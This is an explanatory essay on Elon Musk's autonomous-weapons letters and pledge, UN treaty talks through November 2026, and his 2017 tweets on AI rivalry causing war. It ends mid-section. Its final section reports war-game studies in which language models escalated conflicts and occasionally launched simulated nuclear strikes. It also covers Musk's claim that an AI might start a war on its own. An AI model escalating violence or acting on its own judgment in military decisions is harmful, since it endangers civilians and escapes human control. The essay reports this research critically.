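# Elon Musk on autonomous weapons and an AI arms race among nations

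## The 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons

Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, signed an open letter in July 2015 that called for a ban on certain autonomous weapons. He signed another letter on the subject in 2017 and a pledge in 2018. Once someone launches or switches on an autonomous weapon, its software selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

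The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons with examples. It includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria, but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make every targeting decision. The distinction depends on who chose the target, so a drone does not become an autonomous weapon just by steering itself or holding its course after its radio link fails.

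In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares this kind of autonomy to a chess program. People write the program and press start, but they do not choose its moves. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up, which the operator could not have known at launch. The weapon does not need to be conscious or malicious. Some equipment can operate with or without this autonomy. Russell told NPR, in a report that GBH (2015) carried, that sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone had one mode in which a human approves each killing and another that requires no approval.

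The meaning of the letter's last sentence depends on a second term, "meaningful human control", a standard for how much human judgment an attack must involve. Governments have never agreed precisely what it requires. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reports that Article 36, a British non-profit, coined the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff, a political scientist who signed the letter, told the magazine that everybody liked the way it sounded, and then asked, "but what does it mean?"

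### Who wrote it and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Musk had already supported its January 2015 letter on AI safety and given $10 million for research grants in that field. On 1 July 2015, four weeks before the weapons letter appeared, Roff and Article 36 won $104,000 of that money to study autonomous weapons and work out what "meaningful human control" should involve. The weapons letter, which Musk endorsed, used that phrase without defining it.

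The letter was Russell's idea, and Musk did not write it. Human Rights Watch had asked Russell in 2013 to support a campaign against "killer robots". In April 2015 he addressed diplomats in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and the main forum for talks on autonomous ones. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked his talk, but the Americans and British disliked it. Russell and others in AI who wanted a treaty decided that they needed to do more than give presentations.

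Russell launched the letter with Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. FLI helped to organise it, hosted the text and verified the signatures. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI co-founder, was the contact. Huddleston (2015) reported Musk's signature on 27 July, the day before the launch, in *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*. A copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that wants a ban, lists him alphabetically among the signatories.

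Popular Science considered the signatures of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking irrelevant, since neither man worked in AI. The magazine was more struck by the AI researchers who signed, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and more than 50 people from Google. Several of them signed despite having little patience with talk of an AI apocalypse. The magazine's emphasis seems right, because although Musk drew attention to the letter, the researchers had the authority to say what was technically possible.

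The number of signatures depends on the date, because the list stayed open:

- On 29 July 2015 Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, gave more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others.
- On 14 August Walsh (2015), in *We should not dismiss the dangers of 'killer robots' so quickly*, put the researchers alone above 2,700.
- By 15 January 2016 the count was 3,037 researchers and over 17,000 others, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015).
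- Russell's essay, from 2022, has 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.
- FLI's own page gives a total of 34,378 signatures, with no date for the count.

### The argument

The text runs to fewer than 450 words, and the reasoning is compressed.

The signatories began by arguing that autonomous weapons would be "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Many people doubted this in 2015, including some who wanted a ban. Russell recalls that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners expected such weapons in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. As late as November 2017, the Russian ambassador in Geneva told him that they could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

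The signatories wrote that a global arms race is "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with AI weapons. They didn't explain why, but the usual explanation is that each state builds faster because it fears its rivals will get ahead. They mentioned the standard arguments about the weapons themselves, that machines could spare the owner's soldiers and that this might make governments more willing to go to war, but they considered the key question to be whether the race would start at all.

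The signatories predicted that such a race would end with autonomous weapons becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to assassinate people, subdue a population or kill the members of one ethnic group.

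Russell's own argument goes further. Because autonomous weapons need no supervisor, one person could in principle launch enough of them to kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Because the number launched is adjustable, a conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

Finally, the letter cites as precedent the support of chemists and biologists for the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and of physicists for those against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Russell finds the biological case the most telling because self-interest was a large part of the motive. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, and in 1969 President Nixon renounced them after concluding that they would make the United States less secure. The signatories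 accordingly asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The letter doesn't define two of the words in that request. "Offensive" presumably exempts systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but the boundary is unclear. Popular Science described a hypothetical swarm of defensive drones, built only to attack other drones, whose targets are hovering over a crowd of civilians.

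The phrase "meaningful human control" is more problematic because the letter defines autonomous weapons by who selects the target but bases the ban on control. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target but leaves the final choice to software could claim to have kept some control. Campaigners reject that reading. Human Rights Watch (2018), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, treated a requirement for meaningful human control as equivalent to a ban on the weapons, provided the control is "truly meaningful". The United States prefers a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives its commanders more discretion.

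### Ackerman's objections and the replies

Within days, Evan Ackerman, a robotics journalist at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, made the best-known case against the letter. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, Ackerman (2015) argued that a ban on autonomous weapons could not work because "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing". He reasoned that companies and armies both want quadcopters that fly longer, carry more and need less supervision. In a passage reprinted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots*, he argued that nobody is going to halt that research because everybody wants delivery drones.

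Ackerman also thought that armed robots might kill fewer people by mistake. Soldiers follow rules of engagement, and many of those rules depend on questions that sensors could answer, such as whether a person has a weapon and whether it is pointing at anyone. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him comparing this with self-driving cars, where a car even 5 percent safer than a human driver is worth having. If armed robots could reduce casualties, he asked, are we not obliged to develop them? To the worry that they would make it easier to use force, he answered that every weapon since the thrown rock has done so.

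Other critics took similar lines. Galliott (2015), in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless"; he had earlier supported the campaign for a ban and had changed his mind. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, wanted regulation and arms control in place of a ban, as he argued in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*

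Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman jointly in IEEE Spectrum. *Wallace defends AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) records that they wrote together again in October 2015, after a former US army officer described their proposal as "unrealistic and dangerous". Walsh replied to Galliott that a ban limits the use of a weapon even when somebody violates it. He also complained that the critics ignored the endpoint of the arms race by comparing one careful army's robots with that army's soldiers, when the letter was about what happens once everybody has the robots.

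Russell makes the same point about civilians. The claim that autonomous weapons would spare them assumes that armies will use these weapons much as they use piloted drones now. If more parties use autonomous weapons, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each machine aims better than a person. Vice's writer had a simpler answer, that software able to tell a civilian from a combatant could also advise a human soldier, so the benefit does not depend on removing the human.

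Ackerman's point about civilians looks weak after these replies, but his point about enforcement does not. Walsh is right that a ban can be worth having without perfect compliance, but the comparison with chemical weapons makes this ban look easier to enforce than it would be. The letter raises alarm about autonomous weapons partly because they need no scarce materials. That also makes a ban harder to police, since nuclear programmes can be tracked largely because they do need such materials. A piloted drone and an autonomous one may also be the same aircraft with different software, and an inspector could not see the difference from the outside.

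### Autonomous attacks since 2020

The war in Ukraine has tested the letter's forecast that autonomous weapons would become cheap and widespread. Shekhovtsov reports in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* that drones of all types account for 70 to 80 percent of casualties there. That figure is not evidence for the forecast, because it includes piloted drones, which the signatories expressly excluded.

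Much of the AI in these drones also falls outside the definition, because a human still chooses the target. The pilot picks it on a screen, and software completes the approach if jamming cuts the connection. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of this guidance in Ukraine's small drones to 2025. The Decoder, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that it raised hit rates from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Ukraine's AI systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. One Ukrainian manufacturer told the Kyiv Independent, in *AI drones in Ukraine*, that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that mass deployment was a different challenge.

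Reports of attacks in which software did choose the target are few, and their quality varies a great deal.

The earliest example comes from Libya. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020, and he treats the attack as autonomous. The quoted words do not establish that it was, because a person can also engage a target remotely.

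Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that in mid-2024 ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them without any human involvement in the decision. His account became public only in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially fields no such systems. If true, it almost exactly matches the letter's example of machines that hunt people. For now it rests on the word of someone in the drone industry, and Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

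The best-documented case is a Russian attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small winged drone flew at a petrol station and hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators studied that wreck and several others and concluded that Russian forces set an approximate destination and software then picked the exact target, such as a propane tank. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop.

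The investigators belong to one side in the war, but their evidence went beyond how the drone flew. They recovered unencrypted images and code from drones that had failed to explode, and the code showed what kinds of object the software was trained to recognise. The Nvidia chip on board is weaker evidence because, as the company points out, such chips have many uses.

The Zaporizhzhia attack meets the letter's definition because software made the final selection. The letter does not define "beyond meaningful human control", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers this attack, in which a person had chosen the petrol station. The attack also differs from what the signatories pictured in that the software was searching for objects, and the people died because they were nearby.

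More such weapons seem to be on the way. In October 2025, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a Russian drone that identifies and selects its own targets, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 and that some Russian designs can find and strike targets without an operator. Autonomous guidance alone would not make the drones used in Kyiv autonomous weapons in the letter's sense.

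The signatories were right about feasibility, and the sceptics who spoke of 25 or 30 years were wrong. The signatories were also largely right about cost. Guidance modules for small drones sell for $50 to $100, and the chip in the Zaporizhzhia drone reached Russia through resellers although Nvidia does not sell there. There is much less evidence for the forecast that the weapons would spread widely. Two states at war carried out the reported attacks in Ukraine, and none of these cases involves a terrorist group. Libya comes closest to what the signatories feared, since the drones turned up in a civil war despite a UN arms embargo, but it is doubtful whether they operated autonomously.

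Ackerman's hope of more discriminating machines has fared worse. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software in Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human but could not reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

The letter does not mention two other pressures towards autonomy. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and Ukraine, outnumbered by roughly three to one, is short of pilots. Both would push an army to hand decisions to software even if its enemy had no AI. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

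## The 2017 letter to the United Nations and the 2018 pledge

Musk signed his second letter on autonomous weapons in August 2017. He and the other signatories addressed it to the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. These states had recently created a formal body to discuss autonomous weapons, but the body could not hold its first meeting because some states had not paid their dues.

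### How the CCW makes rules

States that join the CCW accept a general convention and then separate protocols, most of which cover one type of weapon. The CCW has five protocols so far, as Løvold notes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and a treaty on autonomous weapons would normally become the sixth.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single government objects. India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). The veto does give the states that build these weapons a reason to take part, and a treaty would achieve little without them. But it also makes new law hard to pass, and the CCW has passed none regulating weapons in 30 years, according to a Guardian report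 summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

CCW members had been meeting on autonomous weapons since May 2014. In December 2016 they agreed unanimously to begin formal discussions and set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE consists of government delegations. It works by consensus and can only report to the full membership, which decides what to do. A government that dislikes a proposal can therefore block it in the GGE or, failing that, when the full membership meets.

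The GGE was due to meet for the first time on 21 August 2017, but the meeting did not take place because a small number of states had failed to pay their contributions to the UN. The next meeting was scheduled for November.

### The letter from company founders

Walsh released the letter on the day the GGE had been due to meet, at the opening of an AI conference in Melbourne. He and Russell had launched the 2015 letter at an earlier conference in the same series. According to the press release, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed the 2017 letter. Founders from China and Russia signed, but none from Israel or South Korea did.

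In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others could repurpose their technologies for autonomous weapons. They also offered the GGE technical advice from their engineers. Thousands of researchers had signed an earlier open letter in 2015, and Walsh hoped that industry support would add urgency. The University of New South Wales, where he worked, called the 2017 letter the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Until then only one company, Clearpath Robotics of Canada, had formally called for a ban.

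The founders wrote "as companies", but a founder's signature did not necessarily commit the company. Alain Garnier signed as the founder of a firm that Thales, the French defence group, had bought. Gary Marcus signed as the founder of a firm that Uber had bought, and Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman signed as founders of DeepMind, which Google owned.

The founders warned that autonomous weapons would allow war on a greater scale than ever, and "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They feared that despots and terrorists could use the weapons against innocent people, and that hackers could make them behave in undesirable ways. Scale and terror were already part of the case for a ban in 2015, but speed and hacking were new. The founders didn't explain why speed is dangerous, but presumably they worried that machines would react to one another before a person could step in. If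 so, speed is also a reason for armies to drop human control, since the side that waits for a person to approve each shot will be slower.

### What the founders asked for and what the publicity announced

In the 2017 letter, the founders asked governments to find means of preventing an arms race, protecting civilians and avoiding destabilising effects, and they ended by imploring them "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", although the 2015 signatories had asked for a ban outright. A ban would meet the founders' request, but so might limits on how armies use the weapons, or even a voluntary code.

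The publicity was much less cautious. The university's press release, which FLI reprinted as *Killer robots* (2017), said that leading companies were urging the UN to ban the weapons. Headlines repeated this and often presented Musk as the leader of the effort.

Three of the signatories, Walsh, Russell and Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath, called for a ban in the press release. Musk did not comment in it, so the evidence that he wanted a ban is his signature on the 2015 letter, and the 2017 letter adds little to that.

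Musk did not lead the effort either. Walsh was a key organiser and the contact for companies that wanted to join, and Gariepy was the first to sign. The letter lists signatories by country and then by surname, so Musk comes after Mohammad Musa of Deepen AI, as "founder, CEO & CTO of SpaceX, co-founder & CEO of Tesla Motor". The press release probably contributed to the impression that he was in charge, since it listed him first in a short selection of names and added OpenAI to his companies.

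### The 2018 pledge

Both letters asked governments to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, announced in July 2018, also commits the people who sign it. It states that the decision to kill a person "should never be delegated to a machine" and calls for laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Because such laws do not exist, the signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using these weapons. The pledge has 5,218 signatures.

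The signers' moral objection was that if a machine decides to kill, the blame may fall on the wrong person or on nobody. Their practical objection was that these weapons make killing less risky, less difficult and harder to trace, which makes them useful for oppression, especially when linked to surveillance data. They also thought one group acting alone could too easily start an arms race, which they wanted to prevent partly through stigma. A public refusal by the people who build AI fits that aim even if no government joins them.

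The pledge is clearer than the letters about which weapons it covers: those that select and engage targets "without human intervention". Its term "support" is much vaguer. It might cover only paying for or promoting such a weapon, or also selling a general-purpose chip, satellite link or AI model that ends up inside one. The pledge includes no test for what counts as support, no body that checks compliance and no procedure for leaving.

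FLI lists organisations and individuals separately, and Musk signed as an individual. There are no known public reports that Tesla, SpaceX or any of his other companies signed, or that he has withdrawn his name, though the absence of reports is weaker evidence than documentary proof. The distinction between a person and a company matters less for him than for most signers because, although SpaceX made no promise, its chief executive would find it hard to say that he takes no part in what it builds. Whether his later conduct breaks the pledge depends on what his companies have built since.

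### Majorities without a treaty

For several years the GGE discussed autonomous weapons without any substantive outcome. In 2023 the CCW's members gave it the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work and, starting in 2024, revised a draft known as the "rolling text" from session to session.

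Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach. As Human Rights Watch describes it, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that by their nature escape meaningful human control, or that target people, and would regulate the rest so that nobody could use them without such control. This approach is narrower than the pledge, which rejects every lethal weapon that selects and engages its own targets.

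By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The same organisation counts 130 states that support a binding treaty in general terms. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Løvold of Lex International, which advocates a treaty, considers the GGE's final report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

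Supporters have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions on these weapons are not binding and have not started treaty negotiations, but they put governments' positions on record. Human Rights Watch gives the voting results for 2023 and 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives those for 2025.

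| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

In October 2026, 163 states backed a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The majorities were large, but the American position changed. The United States voted in favour in the committee vote that preceded the 2023 resolution, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) records. In December 2025 it voted against, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. The 2025 text only called on CCW members to complete the GGE's draft "with a view to future negotiations", and campaigners complained that it was too modest.

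Russia has consistently opposed the resolutions. Computer Weekly lists it among the five states that voted no in committee in 2023, and Russia voted no again in the Assembly in 2024 and 2025.

China abstained on all three occasions, which fits its position in the treaty talks. In April 2018 Chinese diplomats told the GGE that they favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Under such a ban China could design, test and stockpile the weapons, and have them ready if a rival broke the rule. The pledge nevertheless lists China, without qualification, among 30 countries that had endorsed a ban. China's position falls well short of the pledge's own standard, which covers development and manufacture.

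### The review conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide what to do next at a review conference that began in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted treaty negotiations to start that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and by the middle of the week 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

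Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the members never formally adopted an agenda and met informally all week. The United States proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

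Løvold describes how the proposal grew weaker. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the protocol had become "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which need not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to the verb "negotiate". By half past three the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, and the members would "elaborate" an instrument rather than negotiate one.

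They accepted that version. They have until 2028 to produce something, again by consensus, which may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Her description is generous, since the new mandate leaves open the same question about legal status as the 2023 one.

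Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. But diplomats told the Guardian, in the report that Bot Mutiny summarises, that Russia was filibustering in bad faith while the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Russia seems to have made the decisive objections, at least on the final night, but the American plan would not have led to a binding treaty either. According to the same report, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted new binding law, while China and Iran were open to a new protocol. China risks little by being open to one while it can rely on Russia to object.

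Supporters could now leave the CCW. A group of governments did so over cluster munitions in the 2000s and agreed a ban in 2008 through the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks a similar move on autonomous weapons depends on what happens in the next two years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, says 15 months is enough to negotiate a treaty. Such a treaty could pass without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. Its effect on them would depend mostly on the stigma that the pledge was meant to create.

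### What the letters changed

Walsh said in 2017 that the 2015 letter had "helped push this issue up the agenda at the United Nations" and helped to bring about formal talks. The decision to create the GGE came 17 months after the letter, so the letter may have helped. But it is hard to say how much, because CCW members had started meeting on the subject 14 months before the letter, and campaigners were already pressing them to go further.

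Even less can be credited to the 2017 letter. When it appeared, the GGE already existed and had a new date for its first meeting. The number of states calling for a ban rose from 19 in December 2016 to the 30 listed with the pledge in 2018, but nothing shows that the founders persuaded any of them or that Musk's name made a difference.

The General Assembly's resolutions contain some of the same warnings as the letters, about an arms race and weapons reaching armed groups. Human Rights Watch and its allies had been campaigning since 2013, so the overlap is poor evidence that the letters influenced the resolutions. The signatories were better placed to persuade governments that the weapons would soon be technically feasible, but they had not convinced the Russian ambassador who spoke to Russell three months after the second letter.

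## The September 2017 tweets on AI rivalry and a third world war

On 4 September 2017, two weeks after the founders' letter to the United Nations appeared, Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He was responding to an article about a remark by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin.

### Putin's remark

Putin was speaking on 1 September, the start of the Russian school year, at an event for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl. More than a million pupils were due to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). In his opening speech, Putin told them that Russia faced countries with larger populations and better technology, which he described as competitors, not enemies. He did not mention AI in that speech, but discussed it with the students separately.

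Putin said that AI brought "colossal opportunities" but also threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would rule the world, according to Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). But he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly on it, as AP's *Putin* (2017) reports. He said that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology with the world, as it already did with nuclear technology.

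The comparison makes the offer look less generous, since Russia sells nuclear power stations abroad but does not share warheads. Putin also had military uses in mind. The Moscow Times reports that he predicted drones would fight future wars, and that a country whose drones had lost to the enemy's would have to surrender. He said Russia had to start work at once to avoid ending up last.

### Musk's posts

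Futurism reprinted five of Musk's posts from that day. In the first, he named China and Russia, then "soon all countries w strong computer science", and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo."

In the second tweet, Musk wrote that the war "may be initiated not by the country leaders, but one of the AI's", if the AI decided that a preemptive strike was the "most probable path to victory". Futurism paraphrased this as a belief that an AI would start the war, but Musk wrote only "may". He also used "preemptive" loosely. The word normally describes an attack by a side that expects to be attacked soon, but his wording would also cover an AI that attacked because it expected to win.

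Two replies were about North Korea, which had tested a nuclear bomb the day before. Musk thought that launching a nuclear missile would be suicide for its leaders, and that the country should be "low on our list of concerns for civilizational existential risk" because it had no entangling alliances that could draw the world into war. The claim about alliances was wrong even then, since China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961, and Russia signed one in 2024.

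In the last post that Futurism reprinted, Musk wrote that governments are not bound by normal laws and will take the AI that companies develop "at gunpoint, if necessary".

The posts were consistent with what Musk had said that summer. Gajanan (2017), in *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, recalls that in July he had called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for government oversight. But Musk did not justify the ranking in the first post or explain how a technological competition would turn into a war.

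### How a race could lead to war

One route to war begins with the fear that a rival will gain a lead that nobody can reverse. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who advised Musk's company xAI, described this route in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability threatens its rivals, because it could dominate them if it controls the AI and endanger everyone if it doesn't.

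The rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They think it could keep the peace, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to seek dominance.

Their argument depends on states being able to see how far a rival has got, and on the victim of an attack accepting the loss. If the victim retaliates, the mechanism meant to prevent a war will have started one. Nobody has tested this. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States.

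Speed, which the founders had warned about in their letter, is another route to war because it leaves leaders less time to discover a mistake. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, asked in an interview with Rodriguez how anyone would control escalation, or end a war, "that's happening at superhuman speeds". Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the standard example of what time and judgment can do. In 1983 his warning system reported five incoming American missiles, but he reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have concluded the same.

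A race may also lead developers to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e measures the enmity between them.

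Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader's safety level is s, the team behind can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − d. That is worth doing if s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, its expected payoff from losing. This condition simplifies to s > d/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to d/e without giving the other team a reason to undercut it.

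The chance of disaster is highest when the race is close and enmity between the rivals is high. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6 and reduces the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is in tension with the deterrence proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which requires rivals to watch each other closely, but the two do not strictly conflict because the earlier model doesn't include sabotage. It doesn't include war either, and the disaster it describes is an AI that goes wrong. Musk's prediction follows only if one also assumes that states would put the unsafe AI in charge of something that could start a war.

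### Whether it is an arms race, and whether it is the likeliest cause

Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he pointed out that scholars usually reserve it for rivals that drive up each other's military spending abnormally fast, and that military AI accounted for a very small part of defence budgets. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, so countries can compete to adopt it without stockpiling weapons.

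His budget evidence is now five years old, and the term "arms race" may better fit the narrower competition in autonomous weapons that the 2015 letter predicted. He still worried that competition would lead armies to cut testing short to field systems sooner, and that combat would become too fast for people to manage, so the disagreement is partly about words.

American fear of losing an AI race to China took hold in 2017, after the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. US technology companies soon began using the race as an argument against regulation. Musk drew the opposite conclusion that year, but anyone who describes AI as a contest between nations gives each of them a reason to speed up.

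All of these routes to war are plausible, but that doesn't make AI rivalry the "most likely cause". That phrase ranks it above every other cause, including a war over Taiwan, a clash between Russia and NATO, and a false nuclear alarm. The claim remains an opinion, as Musk labelled it, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate those probabilities and there has been no world war since 1945 to check them against. The causes also overlap. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so if China and the United States fought over the island, historians could argue indefinitely about whether AI was the reason.

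### Language models in simulated wars

Musk's suggestion that an AI might start the war is easier to investigate, because researchers can put a model in charge of an imaginary country and record what it does.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single model play all eight invented countries in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

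All five models escalated at the start, even in the peaceful scenario, where GPT-3.5's average score went from about 10 to 26. Every model also built up its armed forces, although it could have disarmed. Nuclear strikes were rare in four of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one, and strikes made up about 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. They made up about 7 percent of the actions of a raw version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained for safety or for following instructions. One explanation it generated for a strike was, "We have it! Let's use it."

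Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. The models they tested are now several generations old, the researchers gave some of the countries conflicting goals, and different prompts could have made the models more or less aggressive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, ran a more elaborate experiment with newer models. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

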